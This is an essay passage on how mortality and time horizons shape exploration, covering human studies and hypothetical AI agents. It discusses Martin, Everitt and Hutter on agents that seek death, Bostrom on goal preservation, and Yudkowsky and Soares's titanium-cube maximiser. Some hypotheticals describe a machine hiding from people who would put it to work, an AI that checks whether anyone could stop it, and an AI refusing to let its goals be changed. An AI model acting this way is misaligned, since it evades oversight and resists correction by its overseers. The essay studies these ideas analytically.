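Some critics accept that people might react as Scheffler predicts but deny that they ought to. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman describes an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn and nobody may photograph it, so only the guests will see it. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will admire the sculpture as much as she had expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to regard her work as less valuable. He adds that most people's projects are more like hers than like cancer research, because they mainly affect people who are already alive. He also thinks that people who do lose a meaningful project could often find another.

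Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review in 2014, argued that a claim close to Scheffler's would destroy the value of every life. Suppose people can live valuable lives only if later people do too. Humanity will end eventually, so the last generation's lives would have no value. The lives of the generation before it would then have no value either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return depends on finding new investors.

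Scheffler himself makes the weaker claim that humanity needs a future, without saying that the future must contain valuable lives. Johnston replies that a worthless future would be just as demoralising as none, so it is hard to accept one claim and reject the other. He rejects both, arguing that eating, conversation, music and the use of one's intellect bring a joy that is justified whatever happens afterwards, much as taking aspirin for a headache, in Nagel's example, needs no further purpose.

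Johnston's regress works only if the value of a life depends entirely on the generations after it. If a short human future takes away only part of that value, the last generation would have somewhat poorer lives, but its parents could still have good ones. Scheffler mostly writes about things coming to matter less, so the regress refutes the more extreme claim but not the milder one, which allows that even the last generation has something to live for.

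Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, raises a different objection to Scheffler, who infers from his examples that, in some respects, the survival of strangers matters more to people than their own. Hiller replies that everyone in the infertility scenario faces two losses, since they will die and nobody will replace them. He compares them to a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. The traveller can survive losing the apples if the oranges remain, but not losing both. It doesn't follow that the oranges were worth more, because the traveller could equally have lived on the apples. In the same way, people who could live indefinitely might mind less that no one came after them.

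Hiller also points out that the society in James's novel breaks down partly because people hoard goods for an old age with nobody to look after them. Ordinary self-interest can explain this hoarding without assuming that people's lives have lost meaning. He argues that the whole matter is an empirical question and that philosophers should work on it with social scientists.

Nobody can run the doomsday experiment, but some people have sincerely believed the end was near. After the Second World War, the physicist Richard Feynman sat in a New York restaurant working out how much of the city an atomic bomb would destroy. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy to make something so useless. Almost forty years later, he said he was glad they had gone ahead.

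The psychotherapist's essay describes a similar reaction to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its illustrative character, Alex, works on anti-ageing drugs. He concludes that such an AI will either kill everyone or develop the drugs far better than he can, so he resigns. Then he stops running, and so stops listening to educational podcasts too, and begins to wonder whether to floss his teeth. His resignation fits the cancer researcher's reasoning. Giving up the podcasts is closer to what James imagined, because Alex could still have learned from them and enjoyed it. Alex recovers by making peace with his brother and volunteering with homeless people, who need help now whatever happens later.

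### Shorter horizons in the laboratory

Alex gave up the things that take longest to bring a benefit, and learning is often one of them. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) reports a direct test of whether people explore less when they have less time to use what they find. Participants played a game with two slot machines, now called the Horizon Task. Each machine gives a number of points that varies around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, so that in some games the player sees three results from one machine and only one from the other. The player then has either one free choice or six.

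As with the levers, learning about the less familiar machine is useful only if more choices follow. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) write in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* that an ideal player should treat the less familiar machine as worth 3 extra points when six choices remain and no extra points when one remains. If the familiar machine has averaged 52 points and the other has paid 50, the ideal player tries the less familiar machine with six choices left and takes the familiar one with one choice left.

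Wilson and colleagues found that people's choices shift in the same direction as the ideal player's. With more choices ahead, people chose the less familiar machine more often, which the researchers call *directed exploration*. Their choices also became more variable, which is *random exploration*, a less deliberate way of finding something better. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* describes a later, similar experiment in which people with more choices ahead picked the option with the best record much less often. The size of the change was about 0.8 on a scale whose maximum is 1.

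People also differ in how much they care about later rewards. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compared players' behaviour in the Horizon Task with their answers to questions about taking a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. Players who discounted the future more steeply did less directed exploration, which matches the lever calculation.

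Phelps and colleagues note, however, that in earlier studies younger adults often gave the less familiar machine a larger bonus than the ideal player would. The extra could come from curiosity, a liking for uncertainty or miscalculation, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the game alone.

### Growing old

Old age is in some ways like a game with one choice left. The psychologist Laura Carstensen proposes in her *socioemotional selectivity theory* that people who expect a long future put more effort into acquiring knowledge and meeting new people, and that as the time they expect to have grows shorter, they turn to goals that are satisfying now, especially close relationships.

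In a study Laura Carstensen published with Barbara Fredrickson in 1990, people chose whether to spend a free half hour with a close relative or friend, a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have much in common, or the author of a book they had just read. Older people tended to choose the relative or friend, and younger people were less likely to. But when younger people imagined that they were about to move across the country alone, they also preferred someone they knew well. In 1999 Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz asked older people to imagine that a medical advance would give them twenty more years of healthy life, and their preference for familiar companions largely disappeared.

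These results suggest that how much time people expect to have left, more than their age, changes what they look for. The results are based on imagined choices about company, which are not closely related to exploration in general. They also describe people's goals changing rather than disappearing, since an older person who would rather see her sister than meet a novelist still has plenty she wants to do.

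Phelps and colleagues tested exploration more directly by giving the Horizon Task to 141 younger and 157 older adults, who each played 144 games. Older adults chose the less familiar machine less often, whether they had one choice left or six. Yet both groups gave more weight to trying that machine when they had six choices left, and the increase was about equally clear in each group. The groups differed in random exploration only in the longer games, where younger adults' choices became more erratic than older adults'.

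A shorter life expectancy doesn't explain these differences well. Each game gave everyone the same number of choices and ended within minutes, so a seventy-year-old had as much time to use the information as a student did. The older players were also less drawn to the unfamiliar machine in games with one free choice, where information was useless to players of any age. They may have brought a habit of caution from the rest of their lives, which would be consistent with Carstensen's theory. A rival explanation is that exploring takes mental effort, which becomes harder with age. Phelps and colleagues inferred from the players' response times that older adults wait for more evidence before choosing, perhaps to compensate for a noisier impression of the two machines. That would make their choices less random even if they weren't thinking about death.

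The older players explored less but were no worse at the game. They picked the better machine 76.3% of the time and the younger ones 75.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Younger players did worse on the first free choice in the longer games than in the short ones, because they were trying things out.

Outside such games, a person's remaining years are often the wrong horizon. A seventy-year-old oncologist who runs a ten-year trial may never see the result, but her patients' children will benefit from it. If she wants to prevent cancer, information is worth gathering for as long as somebody can use it, and her death matters only because it stops her from doing the work herself. Hiller mentions a large body of research on what the psychologist Erik Erikson called *generativity*, a concern for later generations that often deepens with age. People with this concern have reasons to explore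 that extend well beyond their own lifetimes, and Scheffler's asteroid would take those reasons away.

People therefore keep most of their goals despite knowing they will die, including some that take longer than a lifetime to achieve. Mortality does give them less reason to gather information that only they could use, and only much later. A man with a year to live has little reason to start a course that would qualify him for a new career in five years, but he may still want to know how the novel he is reading ends. The evidence that people respond to this weaker incentive is good for short games but thinner for whole lives.

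## A machine that faces an end, or faces none

People know they will die and still pursue goals, but we can't infer from this what a particular machine would do. The machine may lack whatever keeps people going, whatever makes them despair, or both.

### Where the comparison with people fails

People have drives that persist even when they see no reason to act. Someone convinced that nothing matters will still get hungry and will still jump out of the way of a bus, because evolution favoured ancestors who ate and fled without needing a reason. Bostrom expects similar drives in an intelligent alien, because it too would have evolved, but he points out that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury or offspring at all. Its wants come from its training or design, and if they were weak, it would have no biological drives to motivate it instead.

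This difference could also make a machine steadier than a person. In a discussion on The Philosophy Forum started by the user schopenhauer1, another user suggests that human crises about meaning come from human needs. An AI without those needs might never care whether its goals were meaningful, and might keep computing. A chess program, for example, searches for the best move in its thousandth game just as it did in its first.

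The human comparison works best for a machine copied from a human brain. Bostrom says such a machine might inherit the original person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. It might then keep going for the reasons people do, and it might also share Tolstoy's despair.

A machine's end may not resemble death either, because its owner can pause it, copy it, or restore it from a backup. How much each of these matters depends on the machine's goal. A machine that computes digits of pi might lose nothing from a hundred-year pause, but the post machine would fail at its job if it were paused for a week.

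Suppose a machine choosing between the known and the unknown lever has one pull left before its owner scraps it, and a second machine with the same program will then take over for nine pulls. If the first machine wants only the points it collects itself, trying the unknown lever loses it 0.2 points on average compared with pulling the known one. If it wants points to be collected by any machine, it should try the unknown lever and leave a note about the result, because over their ten pulls the two machines can expect to collect 1.15 more points than if they always pulled the known lever. The horizon for this second goal lasts as long as some machine can use the note.

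People can also care about results they won't live to see, as the oncologist with the ten-year trial does. Most people value their survival for its own sake too, but Bostrom notes that designers could build an agent that doesn't. Such an agent might still want to survive because it could then do more for its goal. For software that can easily change bodies or make exact copies of itself, he thinks keeping the goal would often matter more than keeping any particular machine. If the owner of the post machine left its body and memory alone but changed its goal to polishing floors, the machine would survive but stop delivering the post.

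An agent's goals also determine whether a wider catastrophe matters to it. Scheffler's asteroid would thwart a machine whose goal was to preserve seeds for future farmers, but it would make no difference to one whose only goal was to count the sand grains on Boracay and which expected to finish before the asteroid hit.

The end of everything would defeat some goals. Imagine a machine that wants a monument to stand forever and sees no value in one that stands for only a trillion years. If it were certain that nothing can last forever, all its options would be worth zero, and it would have no reason to do anything. Few goals are like this, because partial or temporary success counts for something under most of them. Even this machine would be indifferent only if it were completely certain. If it thought there was one chance in a million that a monument could last forever, building one would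 be better than not building, since it cares about nothing else.

### The case for a machine that stops wanting

The bleak prediction dates back to at least 2009, when MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* suggested that an advanced but "improperly motivated" intelligence might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games for the rest of its existence. The essay compares this machine to Marvin, a robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with an enormous intellect who mostly complains.

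A machine that plays video games still has a goal, so this example is about a poorly chosen goal rather than a missing one. A more practical concern in the essay is that motivation might fade as machines design their successors, so engineers would need to give each machine a desire to pass its motivation on. If each machine had a 90% chance of doing so, the original motivation would have only about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations. But a machine that didn't inherit the original goal could have a different one instead of none.

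In the forum discussion, schopenhauer1 makes a more radical argument, based on the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. Schopenhauer thought that a blind striving with no final purpose, which he called the will, drives all living things, and that each satisfied desire gives way to another. According to schopenhauer1, an AI would have intelligence without this striving, so it would see no point in maintaining itself and would eventually shut itself down.

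Another user replies that programmers can write goals and motivation into code. schopenhauer1 answers that the most advanced AI would have moved far beyond its original program and simply exist with full knowledge of itself and its surroundings. The other user objects that such a thing would be more like a library than an intelligence.

That objection is good, though it depends partly on what we call intelligence. Even if we called such a system intelligent because of what it knew, we could infer nothing from its inactivity about machines that do select actions.

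In *Robot says*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argues that computers can't have needs, cravings or desires, and that this is a bigger obstacle to an all-powerful AI than any lack of intelligence. She may be right if a need has to be something a living body feels. But a machine can pursue a goal without needs in that sense. A chess program doesn't need to win in the way an animal needs water, yet it chooses moves that make winning more likely.

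A gentler and perhaps stronger version of the argument imagines the machine as content rather than despairing. A cat asleep in the sun seems to lack nothing, while people are dissatisfied because they can imagine something better. A superintelligence might be clever enough to escape this dissatisfaction by editing its own desires, since removing an unsatisfied desire might be far easier than satisfying it. On this view, its inactivity would be an achievement that only a less capable mind would mistake for failure.

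This version assumes that the machine wants to be free of dissatisfaction. People want that because dissatisfaction is unpleasant, but a machine that felt nothing unpleasant would gain no relief from resting. A mind that could edit its desires might also choose stronger ones. A contributor to the forum mentions Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a simulated man changes his motives so that he tirelessly enjoys making table legs.

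### From no justification to no goal

According to the argument from pointlessness, an intelligent machine will have no goals because no goal has a final justification. Nagel doubts that goals need one. Even if they do and none exists, the conclusion follows only if the machine drops every goal it can't justify, and whether it does depends on how it works.

The post machine could understand the argument, agree with it, and go on delivering letters. Its program selects whichever action gets the most letters delivered, and learning that delivering letters has no cosmic purpose doesn't change which action that is. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, believing that everything is pointless can't by itself produce a wish to stop.

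Hume may have been wrong, and some beliefs may motivate or discourage anyone who fully grasps them. Bostrom points out that an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override such a belief, or could be highly intelligent without ever acquiring it. A defender of the pointlessness argument therefore has to show that any highly intelligent agent would acquire the belief and that it would override any desire a designer could install.

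Even if the machine could delete its goal, it would usually have a reason not to, because it would judge the deletion by its current goal, and fewer letters would arrive afterwards. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent with a final goal about its own goals. A machine that wanted above all to have only justified goals might delete all its others. It is less clear whether it should also delete the demand for justification, which may have no final justification either. An engineer could build a machine that did this and then stopped, but it would stop because of its unusual goal, and an equally intelligent machine with a different goal would continue.

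Doing nothing also needs a preference, or at least a default. On Nagel's reasoning, if nothing matters, sitting still is no better than carrying on, so what a machine does depends on how its program settles ties. It might wait, choose at random, or take the first action on a list. Shutting down is also an option. In one post, schopenhauer1 suggests both that the AI would find it most logical not to exist and that it would regard existing and not existing as equivalent. If they are equivalent, it has no reason to prefer shutting down.

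A machine that positively wants rest, by contrast, has reason to work and to learn about whatever might disturb it. Suppose it gets one point for each year of undisturbed rest, and that at the end of every year there is a 10% chance that people will put it to work permanently. If it rests from the start, it can expect ten points. If it first spends a year without rest finding somewhere to hide, and this cuts the yearly risk to 1%, it can expect 90 points, even allowing for the 10% chance that people catch it that first year. If it wanted to rest for ten billion years, it would have to plan for the death of the sun, which might mean learning about other stars.

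Other AIs could also be a threat. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the podcast host Liron Shapira and the AI researcher Craig Kaplan debate whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" AI that wants to conquer the universe. A stoner that cared about its future rest would have reason to watch for a Caesar, but one that wanted only to avoid effort now would not, and would be almost completely indifferent. A machine that wanted to be switched off permanently might be somewhere in between, because it would first have to make sure that nobody could restore it from a backup.

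### Death as missing probability

A machine could also want to stop because of how its rewards add up, without any thought about meaning. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies agents that receive an observation and a numerical reward after each action and try to maximize their total reward. The paper defines death as the point when observations and rewards stop, so that the agent can take no more actions.

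To represent this, the agent's probabilities for what it will see next may add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to seeing a green light and 0.3 to seeing a red one, and considers no other observation possible. The missing 0.1 is the probability that it will see nothing because it has died. In symbols, the probability of death after a given history and action is

$$L = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e),$$

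where ν(e) is the probability of each possible observation and reward, e, after that history and action.

The agent rates a plan by multiplying each possible reward by its probability and adding up the results, giving later rewards less weight if it discounts the future. Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, just as a reward of zero would add nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of zero at every step. This holds even if nobody programs in that zero and the agent has no explicit idea of death.

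Suppose an agent can either live for two more steps or die immediately. It receives a reward of 0.6 for each step it lives, with no discounting. An engineer then subtracts 1 from every reward.

| Reward per step | Total from living | Total from dying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |

The first agent avoids death, and the second seeks it. Subtracting a constant normally changes no decisions, because it lowers the value of every option by the same amount. But here it lowers the value of living by 2 points and leaves the value of dying unchanged. If the engineer also made death an explicit state with a reward of −1 per step, dying would be worth −2, and the agent would again prefer living by 1.2 points.

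The general results follow the same pattern. An agent that knows how its world works and never receives a negative reward will avoid certain, immediate death. If all its rewards are negative, it will choose certain, immediate death whenever it can. In their proofs, Martin and colleagues assume that the agent always has some option whose value isn't zero, because otherwise it has no interesting decision to make. A machine that found everything pointless would fall into the case they exclude, since living and dying would both be worth zero to it.

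In this model, an agent seeks death when it expects the rest of its life to be worth less than zero. Hume made a similar claim about people in the paper's epigraph, that age, sickness or misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation". But an engineer could produce the second agent by writing the rewards on a different scale, without changing anything else about its world. Greater intelligence would make it better at finding a way to die. If it had none available, it would have reason to explore until it found one.

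Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, before it could become dangerously powerful. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a major design problem. They also warn that their agents need more computation than any real machine could perform, so real machines may behave differently.

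An agent that doesn't know how dangerous its world is may become overconfident about surviving. Suppose it starts with equal belief in a safe world and in one where every step carries a 10% risk of death. After it survives 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous world falls to about 11%. If the world is dangerous, the agent's luck has misled it, and it can never learn from its own death, the one event that would correct it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal learner, becomes ever more certain that its current course won't kill it, as long as it survives. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, it can't learn from its survival whether it would survive a jump.

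### The boredom of living forever

A machine that expected to live forever might face the opposite problem. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" that an immortal human life would eventually become intolerable, and concluded that it is good that we die. He took his title from an opera by Janáček about Elina Makropulos, a singer who drinks an elixir that lets her live for 300 years. She loses all interest in life and refuses another dose.

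His argument relies on a distinction between two sorts of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive. A person may want to eat whenever she is hungry, but that gives her no reason to stay alive. Others, which Williams calls *categorical desires*, do give her one. She may want to raise her child or travel the world, and death would prevent both. Most people have many categorical desires, and Williams thought their lives would lose meaning only if they lost all or most of them.

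The claim that living forever leads to boredom can be read in several ways. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman rejects the reading on which an immortal must keep the same desires forever and tires of repeating herself. That argument would be weak, since people acquire new interests all the time. On the reading Gorman prefers, a person's character limits which projects she could come to care about. If there are only finitely many of these, and each takes a finite time to exhaust, she will eventually have none left, and boredom will be an accurate response to her situation.

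Gorman replies that some desires can't be exhausted. A painter may want to paint her best picture yet, and each time she succeeds she can want to paint a better one. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will keep finding new ones, because the world and the people in it change. Forgetting might help too, since a person who once tired of the piano might enjoy learning it again after a thousand years.

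But Gorman doesn't think just any endless activity would be enough. A musician who wanted to master every instrument could keep inventing new ones, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell might not hold her interest. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin suggest that repeatable pleasures such as food, music and sex could make an endless life worth living. Gorman objects that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, which pleasure alone can't cure. Gorman concludes that some people might enjoy living forever, but nobody can know in advance that they are one of them.

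A machine could run out of goals without becoming bored. Gorman describes an Eternally Sleeping Beauty who has no memory of being awake and no categorical desires, and points out that it would be wrong to call her bored. A machine that had finished its only task might be like her, with nothing left to do and no feeling about it. A machine that wanted digits of pi, on the other hand, would never run out of them, and they would never have to be interesting. Whether boredom would protect us from a machine with such a dull goal is a separate question.

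Williams's argument is most threatening to a curious machine, because learning is its final goal and it might run out of things to learn. *How Quickly Will Superintelligences Get Bored?* (2015) describes a hypothetical machine that might at first want better telescopes and particle accelerators, but eventually understands all of science and has nothing further to pursue. The essay considers whether minds do less as they know more. That could be true of a machine that wanted only to understand, but the post machine would use complete knowledge to deliver the post.

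The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the search for knowledge would never end. In a 1993 interview recounted in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, he appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some mathematical questions undecided. He thought physics was plausibly open-ended too, because its laws are mathematical. That doesn't follow, because the laws of physics might be finite even if their consequences are not all known, just as the rules of chess fit on a page though nobody has worked out everything that follows from them. A curious machine could still study mathematics forever, but Gorman's trumpet suggests that new questions might stop being interesting even if they never ran out.

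### Thinking in a cooling universe

In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) had earlier asked whether physics would let anyone think forever. He was responding to the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had written that the more comprehensible the universe seems, "the more it also seems pointless". Dyson argued that nobody can calculate the distant future without including what intelligent life might do, and that this raises the question of what purposes such life might have. He concluded that a universe that expands forever need not become permanently lifeless.

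He assumed that living things, or whatever succeeded them, could adapt to lower and lower temperatures and would live more slowly as they cooled. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* explains that he measured a life in subjective time, which passes at a rate proportional to the creature's temperature, so a creature at half the temperature takes twice as long to have the same thought. Each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, which the creature must shed as heat, and shedding it at half the temperature takes half the energy.

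Suppose the first thought uses one unit of energy and the creature halves its temperature before each new thought. The next thoughts use a half, a quarter, an eighth of a unit and so on. The creature can have infinitely many thoughts, at longer and longer intervals, using only two units of energy in total.

A very cold creature can't radiate its waste heat fast enough to think continuously, so Dyson proposed that it hibernate. As *Scientific Eschatology* explains, the creature would be active at a higher temperature for a while, then hibernate at a much lower one. It would still shed heat while hibernating, and would hibernate for a growing share of the time.

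It would also need an ever larger memory. Dyson proposed storing information in the angles between objects such as stars, because the capacity of such a memory would grow as the universe expanded. He wanted his immortal to remember everything, whereas Gorman's might be glad to forget the piano. An essay reposted by Up@dawn 2.0 (2020) quotes Dyson as saying that immortality seemed "hardly worthwhile" if one had to erase one's origins to make room for new experience.

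Dyson wrote about a universe whose expansion gradually slows. In the late 1990s, astronomers found evidence that the expansion is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out the consequences if the cause is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never thins out. Such a universe has a minimum temperature, and a creature could get colder than that only by spending energy on refrigeration. In the example above, if the temperature couldn't fall below an eighth of its starting value, each thought would use at least an eighth of a unit. Two units of energy would then be enough for only five thoughts.

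Hibernation wouldn't solve the problem, because the sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses power and eventually fails. Krauss and Starkman also argue that a civilisation could gather only a finite amount of energy and information, even in a universe without a cosmological constant. A finite memory eventually has to erase something to make room, which uses energy too. They conclude that "life cannot be eternal", though it could last an astronomically long time. This broader conclusion is less secure than the one about a cosmological constant. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* calls it controversial whether life could go on forever in a universe whose expansion slows.

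The accelerating expansion also sets a deadline for exploring the universe. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in a little over two trillion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will have stretched so much that nobody here could detect it. So a curious machine would have reason to study distant galaxies before nearby ones. So would a machine that wanted to know about distant galaxies only as a means to something else, if it expected to use what it learned.

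If Krauss and Starkman are right, even the longest-lived machine has a very large but finite number of choices, like the agent with the levers. It may still run out of things that interest it, since it could finish many projects in trillions of years. A machine that wants only an eternal monument would be worse off, because its goal would be impossible. But it has no other use for its time, so it should check their calculations before giving up.

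## An AI that wants only titanium cubes

Many people who expect superintelligent AI to go well assume that it would share some human feelings, such as sympathy, a sense of beauty or curiosity. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this, using curiosity as their main example. They claim it isn't *convergent*, meaning that minds which start without it have no general reason to acquire it. They illustrate this with two imaginary machines, one that wants the universe to contain as many tiny titanium cubes as possible and another that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as it can.

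### Finding things out without enjoying it

A mind can investigate whatever it expects to be useful and feel nothing about it. A superintelligence that never investigated anything would fail at much of what it tried, and might even die because of some fact it didn't know. If it had to choose between loving discovery and ignoring the unknown, it would have good reason to make itself love discovery, but Yudkowsky and Soares call that choice a false dilemma.

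People feel an urge to investigate and take pleasure in it, and they usually approve of curiosity too. They like being curious, and even feel some fondness for a raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container in the trash. A machine could investigate without any of these feelings.

The machine could learn from past cases what is worth investigating, such as an odd patch of dirt that might hide treasure. It might always check a strange squawking in the bathroom but never wonder why its hand is still attached in the morning, and it could refine these rules as it saw the results.

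An AI that wants only titanium cubes might become a better investigator than people are. People were long satisfied with the story that an angry Thor was throwing lightning bolts, and students are often bored by the mathematics of how lightning really works, though it is far more useful than the stories. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that human curiosity, which is much older than science, is unlikely to be optimal. However, they are comparing it with a machine that estimates the value of information well, and a machine that estimated it badly might do worse than a curious child.

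Soares had made a similar argument about survival in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023). An AI can't fetch the coffee if a truck has hit it, so it will reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks, even if it has no fear of death. He also answers people who doubt that a machine would care about any objective. He thinks it is hard to achieve goals without trying to in some very general sense, so he expects useful AIs to pursue goals, though perhaps without feelings.

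### Why the cube maker would refuse a pill

Someone might try to persuade the cube maker to become curious by describing how enjoyable discovery is. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an offer to make it seek happiness. The machine correctly predicts that it would then be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that it would spend some resources on happiness, leaving fewer for cubes. It declines because it chooses whatever leads to the most cubes.

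People would reason the same way about the opposite offer. Someone who took an alien's pill and became obsessed with titanium cubes would beg not to be cured. That is no reason to take the pill, because the person deciding whether to take it cares about other things.

The same reasoning applies to a pill that causes curiosity. Suppose the machine expects to make 1,000 cubes, and the pill would lead it to spend 5% of its resources on puzzles unrelated to cubes. It would then make only 950, so it should refuse. But suppose it is missing useful discoveries with its present methods, and curiosity would lead it to enough of them to make its remaining resources 10% more productive. It would then make 1,045 cubes and should take the pill, unless it could get the same gain without becoming curious, in which case it would make 1,100.

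The refusal therefore depends on the machine already being good at finding information whose usefulness isn't obvious, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume of a superintelligence. A machine that is worse at this might have reason to take the pill.

They compare the offer to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening the door is useful for getting to the shops, but someone who took the drug might stay in the driveway opening and closing it.

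The argument also applies to an AI with many goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that wants 200 strange things, including an alien kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. If discovery isn't one of them, pursuing it for its own sake would take resources away from the things the AI does want.

They also point to Stockfish, a program that plays chess better than the best humans without any joy in winning. This shows that great skill doesn't always need feelings, but it is weak evidence about curiosity. Stockfish's programmers gave it the rules of chess, so it never has to find out how its world works.

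### One galaxy for exploring

The cheesecake eater has to taste cheesecakes to learn which is best, whereas the cube maker already knows exactly what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if the cheesecake eater had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind until the end of time.

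Choosing a cheesecake recipe is like trying several levers before settling on one. A single galaxy is only a billionth of the machine's resources. Using one to test recipes would be worthwhile if it made the final recipe better by more than about one part in a billion, even if every trial cheesecake were worthless. The machine would also use that galaxy to investigate any technology with the slightest chance of helping.

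Both machines have final indifference to exploring, but either might search the universe thoroughly. The cube maker would need to find titanium, learn how to travel between galaxies, and find out whether anyone could stop it. For a long time, its surveys might look like those of a curious explorer. If the explorer and the cube maker both found the ruins of a dead civilisation, the explorer might want to know what its songs had sounded like, while the cube maker would check for titanium and danger and move on.

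Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) describes an earlier machine of this kind, which makes paperclips. At first it devotes a lot of resources to finding better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As improvements become rarer, it spends less time thinking and more time producing. Its exploration therefore fades gradually, whereas the cheesecake eater's stops all at once.

In both cases, the search ends because it is no longer worthwhile. That is plausible for cheesecake, since Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the machine's tastes stay the same. But a machine still spreading through space would keep reaching places it had never seen, and any of them might contain a threat or an easier source of titanium. It could have reason to keep exploring while it expanded, and to keep watch afterwards.

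### Whether boredom would stop it

An AI that wants only titanium cubes isn't trying to have fun, because nothing in how it chooses its actions refers to fun. The supplement includes this argument in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, as a reply to people who hope that a machine clever enough to fill galaxies with cubes would get bored and turn to something better.

In his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky listed boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thinks boredom may have evolved to make people explore, but that people now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. An efficient machine doesn't need that, and it will usually do better by repeating the best method it knows than by trying another.

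Human boredom is also selective. People don't get bored with breathing, but playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be unbearable, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that is content because every game looks different. It stops being content when it can watch its own code run and sees the same routine sorting moves over and over. Whether an activity seems repetitive depends on how a mind describes it. Even if the cube maker could get bored, it might be satisfied that each cube contained different atoms.

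Even people vary in how much novelty they want. A commenter on the essay notes that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another says that some players happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others must have each new *Final Fantasy*.

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom helps an organism balance using what it knows against looking for something better. A machine might need a signal with the same function. In the cube maker, though, that signal would indicate that a method had stopped producing improvements, and the machine would look for another way to make cubes. Boredom could protect people only if it made the machine tire of cubes themselves, and even then the machine might switch to a goal that is no safer for people, such as making steel spheres.

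### Drives that paid off in training

A serious objection to the cube maker is that developers train a modern AI rather than writing a goal into it, and training strengthens whatever leads to high scores. If a liking for discovery helps a model score well, the model may keep that liking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states the general principle that we should expect AIs to have motivations that training selects because of the behaviour they produce.

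Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this, writing that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as humans did. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, which they expect to differ from human curiosity. For example, a model rewarded for finding software bugs might love reading code and have no interest in the stars.

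The principle that training keeps what is useful can also be a reason to doubt that an AI would be curious. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that curiosity develops only where it is useful. The environment has to be unpredictable enough to make exploring worthwhile, and the agent has to live long enough, and remember enough, to use what it finds. An AI can learn without meeting many of these conditions. It can learn from recordings of people, who have already explored a great deal through their blunders and stunts. In a fleet of robots that share what they learn, each robot might commit to one guess about the world and act on it until it succeeds or is destroyed. The fleet would learn from every result, even if no robot in it was curious.

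So training may well produce curiosity in some AIs, but the objection doesn't show that it would do so in all of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI which started with a drive towards curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But the argument about the pill also applies to curiosity. A machine that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse a pill that removed its curiosity, since it would expect to discover less. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by distinguishing having a drive from approving of it. A person can have an urge to check their phone and be glad to lose that urge. Whether a trained machine stayed curious would depend on whether training had made curiosity a mere urge or something the machine valued.

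### Whether competition favours other minds

Evolution might also act on AIs after training. According to *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an AI that didn't waste effort on paperclips would become better at surviving than the AIs that did, and would eventually displace them. The essay compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but some small disturbance will knock it over, and it won't right itself.

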